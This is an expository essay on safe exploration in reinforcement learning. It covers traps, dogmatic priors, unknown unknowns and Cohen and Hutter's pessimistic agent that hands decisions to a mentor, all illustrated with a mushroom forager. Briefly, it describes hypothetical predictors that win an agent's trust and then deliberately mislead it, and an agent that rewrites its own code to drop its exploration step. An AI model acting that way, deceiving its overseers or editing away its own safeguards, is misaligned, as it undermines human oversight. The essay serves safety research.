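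The assumption changes how much an agent loses by exploring. Suppose the two bad kinds of mushroom only made the forager ill for 30 days each. If she tasted all 100 kinds, she would lose about 60 days' reward and would then know what every kind does. Over 10,000 days, that is a loss of 0.6%, and the percentage falls the longer she lives. Under such conditions an agent can reasonably be optimistic, treating every untried option as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. If an option turns out to be worse, the agent learns this from the low reward.

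Theorists can prove stronger guarantees if they assume recoverability, which means roughly that no mistake does lasting damage. One such guarantee is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of days, so the average daily loss goes to zero. According to a 2016 result, an agent using Thompson sampling learns to act well from whatever situation it is in, even in worlds with traps, but the proof that its regret is sublinear also requires recoverability.

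Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues regard their result as more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement but still dooms the agent. An agent with sublinear regret must do as well as was possible from the beginning, whereas an asymptotically optimal one need only do as well as it can from where it has ended up.

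They also compare ergodicity with another convenient assumption, that random errors follow a bell curve. Real errors often don't, but methods that assume a bell curve then tend to do only slightly worse. By contrast, a method that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in the real world, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

### The Bayesian reply

An agent could avoid this fate if it were not required to do well in every computable world. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected reward under its prior. It would not eat an eighth helping of kind 40 in the hope of reaching heaven, because it gives that world-model almost no weight. AIXI, the idealized agent introduced earlier, is Bayes-optimal. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given their theorem.

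In a small example of how this happens, an agent can pull either of two levers each day. Lever 0 always gives a reward of one half. Lever 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown day, which may never come, and 1 from that day on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to the day never coming and 25% to lever 1 giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining 25% over all later days. Each day's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's.

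Always pulling lever 0 has a value of 0.5. Trying lever 1 once at the start and keeping to it only if it pays is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries lever 1 on day 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46

which is less than 0.5, so from then on the agent keeps to lever 0. If lever 1 starts paying on day 1,000, it will never find out. It knowingly accepts about a 1% chance of missing a permanent improvement because further tests would cost too much.

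Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, put the obvious question to Cohen. If Bayes-optimal agents avoid the problem, why did the paper call for more theory about "parenting" artificial agents instead of recommending Bayesian optimality? Cohen replied that the simplest version of parenting uses a Bayes-optimal agent and gives it help. Little can be said about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, he wrote, because that depends entirely on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Such an agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one does, but nothing guarantees that it strikes the right balance. If a parent can steer it towards situations where the conflict is milder, it makes sense to use one. (The published paper has the agent hand its exploration over to a mentor.)

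Another reader objected that the theorem is about agents prepared for any possible universe, including one whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people can do well without preparing for that. Cohen agreed that people are right to be fairly sure about physics. But he argued that even with more realistic uncertainty, they must either forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or risk being destroyed.

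### Limits of the reply

Cohen already concedes the most important limit, that a Bayes-optimal agent is only as safe as its prior. A bad prior can make the agent reckless, or too cautious ever to explore.

A second difficulty is that Bayes-optimality guarantees nothing about how well the agent does in the world it is actually in. Learning theorists usually want to show that a class of world-models is learnable, meaning that a single policy's average regret goes to zero in every one of them as the agent's planning horizon grows. The two worlds with the button do not form a learnable class. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy equates saying that a world might contain traps with saying that the class of worlds under consideration is unlearnable.

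With the original rewards, the forager's best policy is to taste one kind and, if she survives, eat it for ever. She has a 2% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing, so her expected regret is 2% of a lifetime's reward. That share stays the same whether she plans for 1,000 days or a million. A prior that includes traps can still be learnable if the agent has a safe way to find them. A forager with a test that always revealed a lethal kind could reduce her regret to zero.

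Bayes-optimality is also hard to compute. In *computational complexity of rl with traps*, Kosoy considers an agent whose prior is an explicit list of small worlds. If none of them has traps, a method based on Thompson sampling gets ever closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If there are traps, this method is almost certain to fall into them eventually. Kosoy first left open whether some other efficient method could cope with traps, and later added that an answer had more or less settled the question. The problem is NP-hard even when nothing in the worlds is random, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

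Even approximating the best answer can be hard. An efficient method must sometimes fall short of the best possible result by an amount on the order of 1 divided by the number of hypotheses. That could be a serious loss with two or three hypotheses, but it is very small with thousands, so the bound does not rule out useful approximations. Some cases are also easy to solve exactly. The forager could work out her best policy in a few lines because all the untried kinds look alike to her.

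### Whose trap is it?

Kosoy equates traps with unlearnability. This has a strange consequence, because whether a class of worlds is learnable depends on how someone has divided it up. In Kosoy's earlier example, action A has a 70% chance of leading to heaven and action B has a 50% chance. If this is a single world with random outcomes, an agent that takes A has no regret, because no policy does better.

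If the outcomes are instead already settled but unknown, and independent of each other, there are four possible worlds:

| A leads to | B leads to | Probability | Is taking A a trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Heaven | 35% | No |
| Heaven | Hell | 35% | No |
| Hell | Heaven | 15% | Yes |
| Hell | Hell | 15% | No, because nothing better was available |

An agent that knew its world would reach heaven 85% of the time, while one that takes A reaches it 70% of the time. The expected regret of taking A is now 15% of all future reward, and no amount of learning can reduce it. Yet the agent's actions, its beliefs about their results and its chance of ending up in hell are the same as before.

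Kosoy describes a case that might be real, in which quantum events seem random but in fact follow a deeper theory that would make them predictable. A strategy could then look optimal to an agent that knew only quantum mechanics and suicidal to one that knew the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that it probably makes no sense to promise an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap. A more realistic goal is an agent that acts optimally given what its designers believe.

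This is a fair objection to using regret as the test of safety. It is a weaker objection to the forager's aim of never eating a lethal mushroom, because a lethal mushroom kills her however she describes her uncertainty. But it does make avoiding every trap she could have known about a more reasonable standard than avoiding every trap.

### Exploring at random to keep beliefs honest

Some decision theorists have nonetheless proposed that an agent take random actions to correct any false beliefs about actions it would otherwise never take.

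In the standard example, an agent can take either five dollars or ten. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how the agent can keep taking the five forever. The agent forms its beliefs with a logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that sets probabilities through a kind of betting market. One trader starts with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the ten, it will end up with less than five. The agent adopts the market's probabilities, so it takes the five. Because the bet applied only if the agent took the ten, the trader gets the money back and makes the same bet next time.

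Making the agent take each action with some small probability ε breaks this cycle. Sometimes it takes the ten by chance, the trader loses, and the agent learns to take the ten nearly all the time. Another reason to explore is that, according to *Musings on Exploration*, an agent's estimate of what would follow from an action can get worse as the action becomes less likely, because the estimate involves dividing by the action's probability. If the agent takes an action one time in a thousand, the division can magnify a small error a thousandfold.

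If an agent tries every action, some of them may be disastrous. An agent that randomly took a fatal action once in every thousand decisions, on average, would probably not survive its first thousand. *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of an aircraft that steers downward when it is already close to the ground. The essay also predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove its exploration step, because it would estimate that it could do better without it. But a commenter argued that the agent would keep the step if it could recognize that exploring was useful.

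Even when random exploration is safe, it can give the wrong answer, because an action taken by chance may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* changes the money problem so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor has only the information the agent has, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent takes the ten at random, it gains the small reward without changing the prediction. It therefore learns to take the ten almost always, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent misses the larger reward.

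In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge only when an agent crosses it as a random experiment. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.5 and being blown up is worth 0. If the agent learns about the bridge only through its experiments, it concludes that crossing is always fatal and never crosses deliberately, even though that would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* considers this an unfair test, since a suitably designed troll could defeat most known exploration methods, and bases its argument on irreversible mistakes instead.

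A commenter on the essay offered a better defence of random exploration. The commenter argued that similar but simpler agents would run most of the experiments that such an agent learns from, so any one agent would have only a small chance of destroying itself. The reply was that the standard theory still requires each agent to keep exploring for ever. A forager who followed it would learn a great deal from simpler foragers who had died before her, but she would still eat kind 40 at random sooner or later.

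## Giving unknown dangers a place in the agent's beliefs

The forager has sorted mushrooms into lethal kinds and edible kinds. Suppose that two of the edible kinds kill anyone who eats both on the same day. None of her world-models contains a deadly combination, so that possibility has a weight of zero. Bayes' rule can never raise it:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × 0 / P(e) = 0

If she sees a fox eat both kinds and die, she concludes that one of the two is lethal. If she has also seen foxes eat each kind alone and thrive, none of her world-models fits what she saw. P(e) is then zero too, and applying the rule means dividing zero by zero.

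A very small weight causes much less trouble. If she had given the combination one chance in a million, six pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the combination is deadly as if it isn't, would have brought her to about even odds. Starting from 1%, she would have needed only two. The evidence would have to come from foxes or other foragers, since she can't safely collect it by eating.

Absolute certainty that an action is forbidden has a similar fault. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a designer who gives a lineage of agents a prior against doing some task. If people never want the task done, a stronger prior means fewer violations. But if people sometimes want it done, the agents have to unlearn the prior, and their losses grow without limit as the designer makes it stronger. The lineage survives any prior of finite strength and eventually learns how often people want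 the task, but an absolute prohibition ends the lineage at its first mistake.

### Considering every computable world

Theorists usually avoid zero weights by assuming realizability, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". Demski and Garrabrant note that without it, the agent may misjudge averages, hidden quantities and causes, and its posterior may swing back and forth for ever. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the agent's odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Eventually heads will be 12 ahead, and the agent will be 99% sure that the figure is 60%, but later tails will be 12 ahead, and it will be just as sure that the figure is 40%.

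One guarantee holds even without realizability. Suppose we score an agent's predictions by the probability it gave to what happened, with a loss of one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and so on. The agent's total loss can exceed that of any world-model on its list by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that model's prior weight. For a weight of 1/4,950, this is about 12.3 bits. But an agent can stay within this limit and still die. If the agent gives a mushroom a 0.1% chance of being lethal and then dies from eating it, the agent loses only about 10 bits.

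AIXI's list covers every world that a computer could simulate, which makes it about the longest anyone has proposed. Its weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as feeding a universal computer a program written by coin flips. A given program of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a world that needs a 10-bit program gets about 1,000 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. The list includes a forest with a deadly pair of mushrooms, though that forest needs a slightly longer program than one without the pair.

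Leike and Hutter note that no program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent has to be much bigger than the world it is learning about. A real agent is a small part of its world and can't hold a complete model of it, partly because the model would have to include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability, so nobody knows how well it would do in a world that isn't on its list.

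Other agents make realizability harder to achieve. If a second AIXI lived in the forest, no computer could simulate the forest, so the first AIXI's list would not include that forest. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of worlds that includes agents as powerful as the learner. It gives them all access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult the device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues this work. "Limit-computable" means that a program could reach the right answer by making a guess and revising it, but with no way to tell which guess is final.

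### Dangers nobody has thought of

A real forager works from a much shorter list. If deadly pairs have never occurred to her, she has no probability for them to revise, as she would if she merely thought them unlikely. Philosophers call this limited awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, an introduction to the topic, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or thinking further. So a forager who learned about deadly pairs as a child but forgets them at dinner is unaware of them.

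Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with a simplified case from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and it doesn't occur to her that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. The real moth did wipe out the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests did serious harm. Someone who considered only whether the introduced species would control the pest could not have told these cases apart beforehand.

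Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still prepare for such surprises. People can't predict which new possibilities will occur to them, but they can learn which situations tend to produce new ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Even supporters of the idea admit that scientists can't currently predict all the consequences.

An agent could try to express this expectation by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", to its list. If the forager later thinks of deadly pairs, she can give them part of the catch-all's weight, so they don't start from zero.

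Many philosophers think a catch-all hypothesis is unusable because nobody can say what it predicts. Suppose the forager gives it a probability of 10%, then eats a new mushroom and feels well for a month. If her good health is half as likely under the catch-all as under her other hypotheses, its probability falls to about 5%. If the unknown danger takes a year to make her ill, her good health is equally likely under all of them, and the probability stays at 10%. To choose between these probabilities, she has to say something about the danger, such as that it is a slow poison, and then it is no longer a danger she hasn't thought of.

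De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. Someone who has heard only of novels and poetry has good reason to expect that a wrapped book is neither if she knows that the friend who bought it loves experimental writing. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have failed has reason to expect that today's theories will fail too. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as obscure. A layperson who knows only the names of two theories of fundamental physics understands them no better than she understands "some other theory".

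The forager could base the weight she gives to unknown dangers on how often they have surprised her before. Suppose she has lived in 20 forests, and three contained a danger she hadn't imagined when she arrived. A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of surprises and two to the number of forests, so she would put the chance of a surprise in her current forest at 4/22, or about 18%. If one surprise in ten is fatal, the chance of a fatal one is about 1.8%.

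She still has to decide which actions the surprise might affect. If it would affect only one of the 100 kinds of mushroom, and she doesn't know which, it adds about 0.018% to the danger of each, well below her threshold of 0.1%. If it would make every unfamiliar mushroom deadly, it adds 1.8% to each, and she should refuse them all. She can't tell from her record of past forests which of these is right. That record also leaves out any surprise that would have killed her, so she should add the records of other foragers, including those who died. A blunter method is to pair each world-model with a variant in which some untried action is catastrophic.

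According to De Canson, most critics prefer to leave the catch-all out and calculate probabilities only among the possibilities someone has thought of. This works for a scientist comparing two theories, but it is less useful to the forager, who has to compare a familiar root with a mushroom that might harm her in a way she hasn't imagined. De Canson notes that Steele and Stefánsson use a more modest catch-all for agents who expect to become aware of more possibilities. This catch-all doesn't stand for every other way the world could be.

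### A prior that makes every change look fatal

An agent can give the true world some weight and still never find out that it is the true one. Consider again the button that leads to heaven (1 a day) or hell (0 a day), while leaving it alone pays 0.5. If the agent gives the hell world a weight of w, pressing the button is worth

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0 = 1 − w

This is less than 0.5 whenever w is more than 0.5. If w = 0.6, for example, pressing is worth 0.4, so the agent does not press the button. It then earns 0.5 a day, as it would in either world, so w is still 0.6 after 10,000 days. If the true world is the heaven one, the agent earns half of what it could have earned and never sees evidence that would correct its belief.

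If there really is a 60% chance of hell, the agent is right to leave the button alone. It goes wrong if its 60% has no basis. Leike and Hutter prove that a prior can keep an agent on any policy that a computer could follow. They call it the dogmatic prior, because it makes the agent stick to an arbitrary ideology for fear of hell. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a policy, such as always eating roots, and an ordinary prior over all computable worlds.
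2. Construct a hell world. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world gives it exactly what the ordinary prior predicts. After the first departure from the policy, every reward is 0.
3. Choose a small number ε. Give the hell world a weight of 1/2 and scale the ordinary prior down to a total of ε/2, so that the hell world outweighs it by 1 to ε.
4. While the agent follows the policy, the hell world and the ordinary prior make the same predictions, so this ratio never changes.
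5. A departure from the policy earns nothing in the hell world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following the policy is worth more than ε, the agent follows it.

The theorem therefore requires that the reward the agent expects from continuing with the policy, calculated from the ordinary prior, stay above ε. If it falls below ε, the agent has little reward to lose and may try something else. In the button example with w = 0.6, the agent would press the button only if the familiar option gave a reward of less than 0.4 a day. With w = 0.999, that reward would have to be less than 0.001.

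Scaling down a weight does not make it zero, so every computable world is still on the agent's list and realizability holds. The agent can also learn a great deal about the parts of the world it sees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the prior in which each ordinary world has its own hell twin, which behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy. A root-eater with this prior could learn a great deal about roots and weather and still expect disaster from eating mushrooms.

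Leike and Hutter show how badly an agent with a dogmatic prior can do. In one example, the agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and earns 1 for each correct answer. The prior can commit it to a policy that is right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The result has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to fear losing all later ones. In ergodic worlds of a standard kind, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayes-optimal agent that looks further and further ahead eventually learns to act well.

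Watching other agents may not help if they have the same belief. In a village where everyone believes that leaving the root fields is fatal, nobody leaves, so nobody sees a counterexample. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how agents that each plan as well as their beliefs allow can settle into behavior where none of them sees evidence against its own beliefs, even though some beliefs about untried actions are false. The problem disappears in repeated games where all the agents know their own rewards and can see what everyone does. It remains when they also have to learn what rewards their actions would earn.

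Ordinary learning programs can get stuck in the same way even when nobody designed their prior to trap them. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) tested several priors on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent must swim upstream to reach a large reward. The agent always solved the problem with a prior average reward of 0 or 0.5, taking about 27 and 33 attempts respectively. A pessimistic prior with an average of −1 led the agent to expect losses upstream. On a related problem called DeepSea, the pessimistic agent's regret grew in proportion to the time it spent. Neither problem contains a trap, so pessimism could only do harm there, and the tests don't show how the three priors would compare in a forest with lethal mushrooms.

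Rewarding an agent for exploring whatever it is unsure about does not always solve the problem either. *EUBRL* (2025) gives such an agent a choice between two options about which its prior is confidently wrong. Because the agent is not very uncertain, it has little reason to explore and is very likely to keep choosing the worse option. The paper suggests a weaker prior, which a few observations can outweigh. This helps only if the agent makes those observations, so it would not help a forager who is too afraid to try any mushroom.

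### Whether simplicity rules out imaginary traps

The dogmatic prior looks contrived, and *Musings on Exploration* argues that imaginary traps should rarely be a problem for an agent that favours simple worlds. A world in which pressing one particular button leads to hell needs an extra law that applies only to that button. If this law takes 20 bits to write down, the world's weight falls by a factor of about a million, far below the one half needed to stop the agent from pressing the button.

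The essay adds that an imaginary trap causes lasting trouble only if the agent can't rule it out without trying the action. Most dangers leave other evidence. People can learn what a full nuclear exchange would do from small tests and models. If the laws of physics allowed a huge particle accelerator to destroy the universe, experiments at lower energies should reveal that.

But the length of a description depends on the language. The hell world in Leike and Hutter's proof is long in an ordinary programming language and very short in a "dogmatic" language designed for the purpose. Using the dogmatic language can make an agent that acts eat roots for its whole life. With ε at 0.001, translating an ordinary program into that language adds only 10 bits. Theorists often treat the choice of language as harmless because it changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, which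 limits the extra errors of an agent that only predicts. Leike and Hutter conclude that dogmatic languages should count as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

Simplicity also doesn't penalize sweeping dangers. "Every mushroom is lethal" takes about as many bits as "every mushroom is edible".

A hypothesis that includes specific dangers does take more bits to state, whether the dangers are real or imaginary. Picking out two lethal kinds of mushroom from 100 takes about 12.3 bits, so each pair gets about 1/4,950 of the weight of "every mushroom is edible". But there are 4,950 pairs, so together they weigh about as much as that hypothesis. If these are the only possibilities, and we ignore the few bits needed to state that there are exceptions, each kind has about a 1% chance of being lethal, which is still ten times the forager's threshold.

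Kosoy raised a different objection in a comment on the essay. Some simple hypotheses may predict well until a critical moment and then give deliberately misleading predictions. A short program could describe a world with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might predict the agent's world accurately to gain its trust, then change their predictions when the agent faces an important decision. The program would need no extra law to specify when the predictions change, because the beings would choose the moment. Until then, the agent would have no evidence to distinguish this hypothesis from one that stays accurate. Kosoy's remedy is for the agent to let a person decide at exactly those moments.

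This argument assumes that descriptions of such worlds are not much longer than an accurate description of physics. Kosoy's comment gives no estimate of their length, so it is hard to say how much weight the agent would give these worlds.

Kosoy also doubted that most dangers leave evidence elsewhere. Suppose the only way to escape the eventual death of the universe is to trigger a controlled collapse of the vacuum, which would change the laws of physics in some region. Suppose too that only experiments at very high energies could show whether the collapse would stay controlled, and that those experiments might set off an uncontrolled one. As far as Kosoy knew, current physics allows this scenario.

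### Forcing the agent to learn

One participant in an online discussion of Leike and Hutter's result proposed a remedy for priors that make an agent too fearful to explore. In a learning phase early in the agent's development, an operator would override its choices and make it try many different actions, so that it saw that they didn't lead to hell. After a long enough phase, agents with different priors should reach similar beliefs, although a very unreasonable prior would take a very long time to correct.

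In the button example, a single forced press would show the agent whether the button is safe. But forcing the press is just as dangerous as choosing it, so the operator needs to know already that the button is safe. A forced action may also teach the agent little about other actions. If an elder makes the forager eat kind 1, she learns that not every mushroom is lethal, but she may still believe that all the other kinds are.

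Wei Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. An agent might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would test this during training, so the agent would still hold this belief after the learning phase, and it might lead to disaster. This mistake is the opposite of dogmatic fear, because the agent expects a reward where there is a trap.

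Wei Dai argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. With a bad prior, forced exploration might leave the most dangerous beliefs in place. A learning phase would be useful for a prior in between, if designers could show that a certain amount of forced exploration would make it good. He knew of no proposal for such a prior.

The participant who had suggested the learning phase replied that even an agent with the right prior would need such a phase, because it could not work out all the consequences of its prior at once and would at first act on a rough approximation.

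Another participant hoped to find the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs. Wei Dai answered that no single rate could suit every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit everything anyone has observed, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether the agent should run the experiment depends on how likely that theory is under its prior.

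## Turning beliefs into a rule for refusing actions

A forager whose beliefs leave room for unknown dangers still has to decide which mushrooms to refuse. One possible rule is to eat only what an experienced person has already eaten in exactly her situation. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter write that such a rule may be enough for a weak agent in a simple world. In a complex world, an agent rarely faces the same situation twice, and if the world changes, an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Cohen and Hutter therefore design an agent that judges new actions by what its world-models predict.

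### The pessimistic agent

The agent adds world-models to a set in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until the set holds more than a fraction β of the total weight. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any world-model in the set predicts. It then follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. The designer sets β between 0 and 1, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

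Suppose the forager has three world-models for kind 40. The table shows the average daily reward that each predicts for the rest of her life.

| World-model | Weight | If she eats kind 40 | If she eats roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 40 is harmless | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It causes mild illness | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| It is lethal | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, she keeps the harmless model and the mild-illness model, whose probabilities add up to 0.97. The worst she expects from kind 40 is then 0.7, which is better than roots, so she eats it. If kind 40 is lethal, she has missed the danger. With β = 0.98, a total of 0.97 is not enough, so she keeps the lethal model too. The worst she expects from kind 40 falls to 0, so she eats roots.

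An expected-value rule has no such cut-off. Compared with roots, kind 40 gives her an average gain of 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.2 = 0.464 and a 3% chance of death. She should refuse it if the loss from death is more than 0.464/0.03, or about 15.5, which is 31 times her gain from a harmless kind. She puts the loss at 999 times that gain, so she refuses regardless of β. The pessimistic forager with β = 0.95 would eat kind 40 even if death were a million times worse than a dull meal, because she has dropped the only world-model in which she dies.

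Pessimism can also be too strict. Suppose kind 40 were only slightly worse than roots in the third world-model, at 0.49 a day. With β = 0.98, she would still refuse it, giving up a 90% chance of doubling her daily reward to avoid a 3% chance of losing a hundredth of a point.

Her choice also depends on how she divides her world-models. Suppose she splits "kind 40 is harmless" into 90 world-models that differ only in how the mushroom tastes, each with a weight of 0.01. The lethal model is now second on her list, so even β = 0.1 would keep it. She has become much more cautious, although her probability of dying from kind 40 is still 3%.

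She can't solve these problems by keeping every world-model. If her list includes every computable world, for every action, including eating roots, some world-model predicts disaster. All her options would have a worst value of 0, so she would have no reason to prefer one over another. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments that Chris Gaskett published in 2003, in which very strong pessimism did more harm than good.

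### When the agent hands over a decision

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At any step, the agent can let the mentor choose the action. The agent doesn't know the mentor's policy, but it has a weighted list of possible policies and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the mentor choose.

To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights. It calculates X, the value of that policy in that world-model, and Y, the highest worst-case value it can get by acting alone. It hands over if X is greater than Y plus a random positive number, and also whenever Y is 0.

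Suppose an elder offers to choose the forager's dinners, and she is sure that he would eat kind 40 every day. With β = 0.98, her Y is 0.5, from eating roots. She draws the harmless model 90% of the time, and X is then 1. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time. The mild-illness model adds a little, so she hands over about 23% of the time. If the elder then picks kind 40 and she wakes up well, the weight of the lethal model falls to zero, and from then on she can eat kind 40 without asking.

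The proofs about performance also assume that no real outcome earns exactly 0. The agent can predict a reward of 0, but the designers ensure that it always receives at least a small positive reward. Otherwise, it might repeatedly have no option above 0 and keep handing over. In the forest, death would therefore have to earn slightly more than 0.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter define an event as any set of histories that end in an action. "The forager eats kind 40" is an event, and so is "the forager lights a fire in dry grass". Their main theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given event E for the first time. Over the agent's whole life, the probability that it keeps to this is at least

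1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c is the relative weight of a copy that the proof constructs:

1. Take a copy of the true world that behaves in exactly the same way until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever.
2. Check that the copy is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. A program for the copy runs the true world and checks after every action whether E has happened. If the check is quick enough, the whole program stays within the limits, so the copy has some prior weight. Call it c × w.
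3. Until E happens, the copy and the true world make the same predictions. Bayes' rule therefore treats them alike, and the copy's posterior weight stays at c times that of the true world.
4. Suppose the copy's posterior weight is more than 1 − β. The world-models that the agent drops have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so the copy is too heavy to be one of them.
5. In the copy, any policy that causes E now earns nothing afterwards, so its worst value is 0. If some other policy has a worst value above 0, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause E.
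6. The argument can fail only if the true world's posterior weight falls to (1 − β)/c. In the true world, the expected value of 1 divided by this weight never rises. A positive quantity whose expected value never rises has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. (Otherwise a gambler could buy it at the start, sell when it had grown k-fold and make a profit on average.) So the true world's weight has at most a 1/k chance of ever falling from w to w/k. Setting w/k equal to (1 − β)/c gives the formula.

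For example, let w = 0.2, c = 0.01 and β = 0.9999. The argument fails only if the weight of the true world falls from 0.2 to 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, a twentieth of its starting value. The chance of this is at most 1 in 20, so the agent avoids causing E for the first time with probability at least 0.95. To raise this bound to 0.999, the designer would have to set β to 0.999998.

The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states. The guarantee can fail only if the weight of the true world falls a lot, and whether that happens doesn't depend on E. So the same 95% guarantee covers all events with a c of at least 0.01 at once, without dividing the risk among them.

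The copy in step 1 is a hell world like the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Their hell world had to outweigh everything else to control the agent, but here a weight just above 1 − β is enough, because the agent judges each policy by the worst world-model it keeps. The pessimistic agent can rule out the copy because the mentor can cause E. If the mentor does so and rewards continue, the copy's prediction was false and its weight drops to zero.

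The theorem is useful if the mentor is trustworthy. Let E be "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take". The mentor never causes this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it first, so it probably never happens. This holds only if working out what the mentor would never do stays within the limits in step 2. If the elder never eats a lethal kind, the forager probably won't either, even though nobody has told her what "lethal" means or which kinds are lethal.

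In a post introducing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen applies the theorem to the event "everyone is probably about to be dead". The designers would need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognize this event, not a formal definition of it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies equally to good and bad events. "The forager eats kind 41 for the first time" is an event whether kind 41 is lethal or delicious. The same β that stops her from eating the two lethal kinds therefore also stops her from trying the other 98 unprompted. She avoids dangers she might not recognize by refusing nearly everything new, and relies on the elder to show her what is good.

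The theorem also doesn't cover repeats. Once E has happened and the world has carried on as normal, the copy is gone and nothing stops the agent from causing E again. Suppose the elder once lit a fire in wet grass. The event "someone lights a fire" has then already happened. The forager is still protected from being the first to light a fire in dry grass, because that is a separate event, but the copy for that event takes longer to describe and so has a lower weight.

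The loss of weight is large for complicated events. If the agent favours simple worlds, c is about 0.01 for an event described just by naming one of 100 kinds of mushroom, and about one in a million for an event that takes 20 bits to describe. For the 20-bit event, with w = 0.2, the designer would have to set 1 − β to about one in 100 million to keep the 95% guarantee. The true world's weight matters just as much, and it can be far below 0.2 at first. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many decisions before the agent makes any, so that the true world gains weight first.

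Avoiding delayed harm requires defining a more complicated event. If kind 40 kills a year after the meal, the forager has to avoid "eating something that will probably kill her later". Cohen points out that this event happens at the moment of eating, so the theorem can apply to it. But recognizing it may take much more computation than recognizing a death, and that computation may exceed the limits on the agent's world-models.

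Cohen also questions how useful the agent would be. If β is high enough to make designers confident that the agent is safe, the agent may hand over every decision or never do much better than a person. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the post, sees the same difficulty with any method that uses no information about what people value. Such a method may be unable to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other methods.

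Finally, no computer could run the agent except with a very simple list of world-models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent, but it must still update a huge number of world-models and search through every sequence of actions and outcomes up to some horizon. Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst world-model with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world-model that fits everything seen so far but in which the agent's plan turns out badly. He warns that such shortcuts might lose the safety guarantee.

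### How well the agent performs

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands a decision over to the mentor falls to zero.

Suppose the elder's policy stayed better than the forager's by some fixed margin. She would keep drawing world-models and mentor policies that showed this, so she would keep letting the elder decide and seeing the results. Eventually all her kept world-models would make the same predictions about those results. The elder's policy would then score higher than her own even under the worst of these models, and she would adopt it.

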